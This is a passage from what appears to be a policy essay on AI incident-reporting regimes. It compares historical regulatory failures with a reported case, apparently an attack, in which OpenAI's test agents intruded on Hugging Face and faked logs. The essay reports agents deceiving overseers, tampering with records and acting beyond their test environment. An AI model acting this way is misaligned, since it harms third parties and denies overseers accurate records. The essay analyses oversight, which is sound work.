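| Second recipient | NISA's place inside METI | Mixed: the FDIC judged WaMu's risk more severely but lacked access | One report that reaches a federal and a state office | A federal law may replace the state laws |
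| Deadline for the authority | The OTS's unenforced findings | Weak: the NTSB gets answers but not always action | Act or record reasons within 30 days | Officials without power to demand records |
| Separate investigator | TEPCO's inquiry into itself | Strong at finding causes, weaker at bringing change | A board with subpoena power | Models and logs that change; few experts |
| Staff channel | Officials gave TEPCO material that identified an informant | Strong in aviation, poor in rail | A confidential channel that no employer can close | Small teams, so writers are easy to identify |
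| Career limits | Moves between the FAA and industry | Little direct evidence | Recusal and waiting periods | A tiny pool of experts |
| Independent funding | WaMu's share of the OTS's revenue | Weak: the Federal Reserve was slow without fees | A public budget or a levy on the whole industry | Few payers; budget cuts |

### The Hugging Face attack under these rules

A better reporting trigger would have made the most difference. A rule that required reports of altered logs would have covered the faked records METR found, without anybody having to decide whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, three days after it concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The irregular activity in May might also have been reportable, depending on what the agents did.

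Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported whose agents they were. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, but it did not learn whose agent it was until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Better attribution, which GovAI recommends, could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. Any identifier would have to resist tampering, since agents that fake a log might also remove it.

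If the Office of Emergency Services had been given 30 days from then to act or explain itself, it would have had to say in writing by 22 August why the agents' deception did not count. It has not explained this publicly.

A separate investigator could have examined what METR and Redwood Research agreed to leave out, by starting with May instead of 26 June and assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A second recipient would have made a smaller difference, because the European Commission already knew of OpenAI's role before the public did. A staff channel would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had seen the activity in May and thought the company was ignoring it.

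Career limits and independent funding would probably have changed nothing. California's office applied a narrow definition and had no power to look further, and nobody has suggested that jobs or fees influenced it. Even the better trigger might not have prevented the attack, because a report in June would have helped only if it reached an official who understood it and could order changes, and California had no such official.

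### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a stricter system, modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft types. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computation would need the regulator's authorisation before training. It would have to submit a timetable and forecasts of the model's capabilities, and the regulator would verify its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the results confirmed this, the regulator would issue a deployment card with conditions for the model's use.

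When the proposal appeared, the only federal measures were reporting requirements that no existing model was large enough to trigger. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order containing them. States have since required reports, but none of their laws makes a developer wait for official approval.

The federal government has found other ways to stop a release. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Under a certification system, they would have had to name the requirement each model failed. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their models. It would also let federal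 officials intervene in an emergency, but it would set no standard for when they should.

The proposal's evidence for the FAA's success now looks weak. It credited type certification with only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines but FAA-certified aircraft. The Washington collision killed 67 more people in 2025, although it concerned air traffic control rather than aircraft design.

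The Hugging Face attack makes the proposal for authorisation before training look wiser than it did in 2024, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and a check at release would have come too late. But the attack also complicates the proposal, because certification relies on experiments and here the experiment caused the harm. The FAA controls where and how a manufacturer may fly an uncertified aircraft. An AI regulator would need comparable rules for tests before it asked developers to run more of them.

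### Where the comparison fails

*Certified Safe* lists five challenges for certification, one of which is writing specific requirements that a developer can demonstrate and that would guarantee a model is ready. The FAA had decades of accidents to draw on, and its analysts could estimate how many more crashes the MAX fleet might suffer. Nobody can make such an estimate for an AI model with similar confidence. Matias and Zhang add that no standards exist even for describing AI incidents, so two developers could report the same event in ways that an official could not compare. Unlike certification, reporting rules can start without an agreed level of acceptable risk, and the reports may help to establish one.

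The pool of reporters also differs. Every airliner has an owner and a crew, and the manufacturer knows where its aircraft went. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't track what people do with it. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from one computer to the next. A law that covers a handful of companies above a computing threshold would not require anyone to report such a worm.

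AI rules can also go out of date quickly. Boeing was still amending a 1967 certificate in 2012, but an AI model can be surpassed within months. Rules about conduct, such as a ban on agents leaving their test network, should last longer than rules about model size. Officials' expertise also goes out of date, so a specialist who returns after a long waiting period could no longer understand the systems.

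The most important difference is that governments want powerful AI for their own use, whereas the three historical cases are mostly about officials who deferred to firms. A report that an unreleased model can break into protected networks is a warning, but it also alerts a military or intelligence agency to a useful tool. Officials might keep the report secret and let the developer carry on, even if the developer never asked them to. Carpenter and Moss's test would not detect this because it covers only the industry's influence.

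Japan comes closest, since the government's energy policy may explain much of NISA's leniency. But METI wanted electricity and had no reason to hide that. The dealings of June 2026 show that officials can also be harsh and then relent in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developer fixed a danger or offered something in return. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The historical cases offer little guidance on overseeing such a government, except that sending reports to a recipient outside the executive branch becomes more valuable.

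Some researchers still find the comparison close enough to build on. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-science research as "security-critical" sectors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics of the analogy object that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful across the whole economy. Hatz replies that a cautionary lesson does not require the two technologies to be closely similar, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

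That defence applies better to the failures than to the remedies. A manager in any industry can classify a fault as maintenance, and an overworked official can accept the manager's account. But NASA's reporting scheme for pilots did not transfer well, since most railway companies did not join the version NASA ran for them.

### Would a captured authority be worse than none?

A sceptic could accept all seven features and still object that industry will capture the authority, which would then do harm by reassuring the public and protecting large companies from small ones. The concern about reassurance has support, since investors who could not see the supervisor's findings on WaMu put new money into its parent company months before the bank failed.

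A captured reporting office would mislead fewer people than a captured licensing office, because a certificate implies that a model is safe and a duty to report incidents does not. It might also leave useful records. Examiners' files at the OTS did not save WaMu, but Senate investigators could later use them to reconstruct who had known what. If a second agency had received the same files in 2006, it could have acted on them before the bank failed.

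The danger that reporting rules will protect large companies from smaller competitors is less serious at present. If reporting cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the level above which California requires a published safety framework, and 5% for a company with $100 million. Thresholds like California's spare small firms most of the cost. The largest companies have not acted as though reporting laws protect them. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Large developers might come to like a regime with expensive licensed verifiers, since only they could easily afford it.

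The objection is strongest on liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence against reasonable practice, so even voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight. If a captured authority's approval shielded developers from lawsuits, the public would lose a protection it already had and could be worse off than with no authority at all. Candid reporting requires less protection than that. A law could keep a company's incident report out of court while leaving its logs and employees open to subpoena. The company would then lose nothing by reporting, but could still be sued for the harm.
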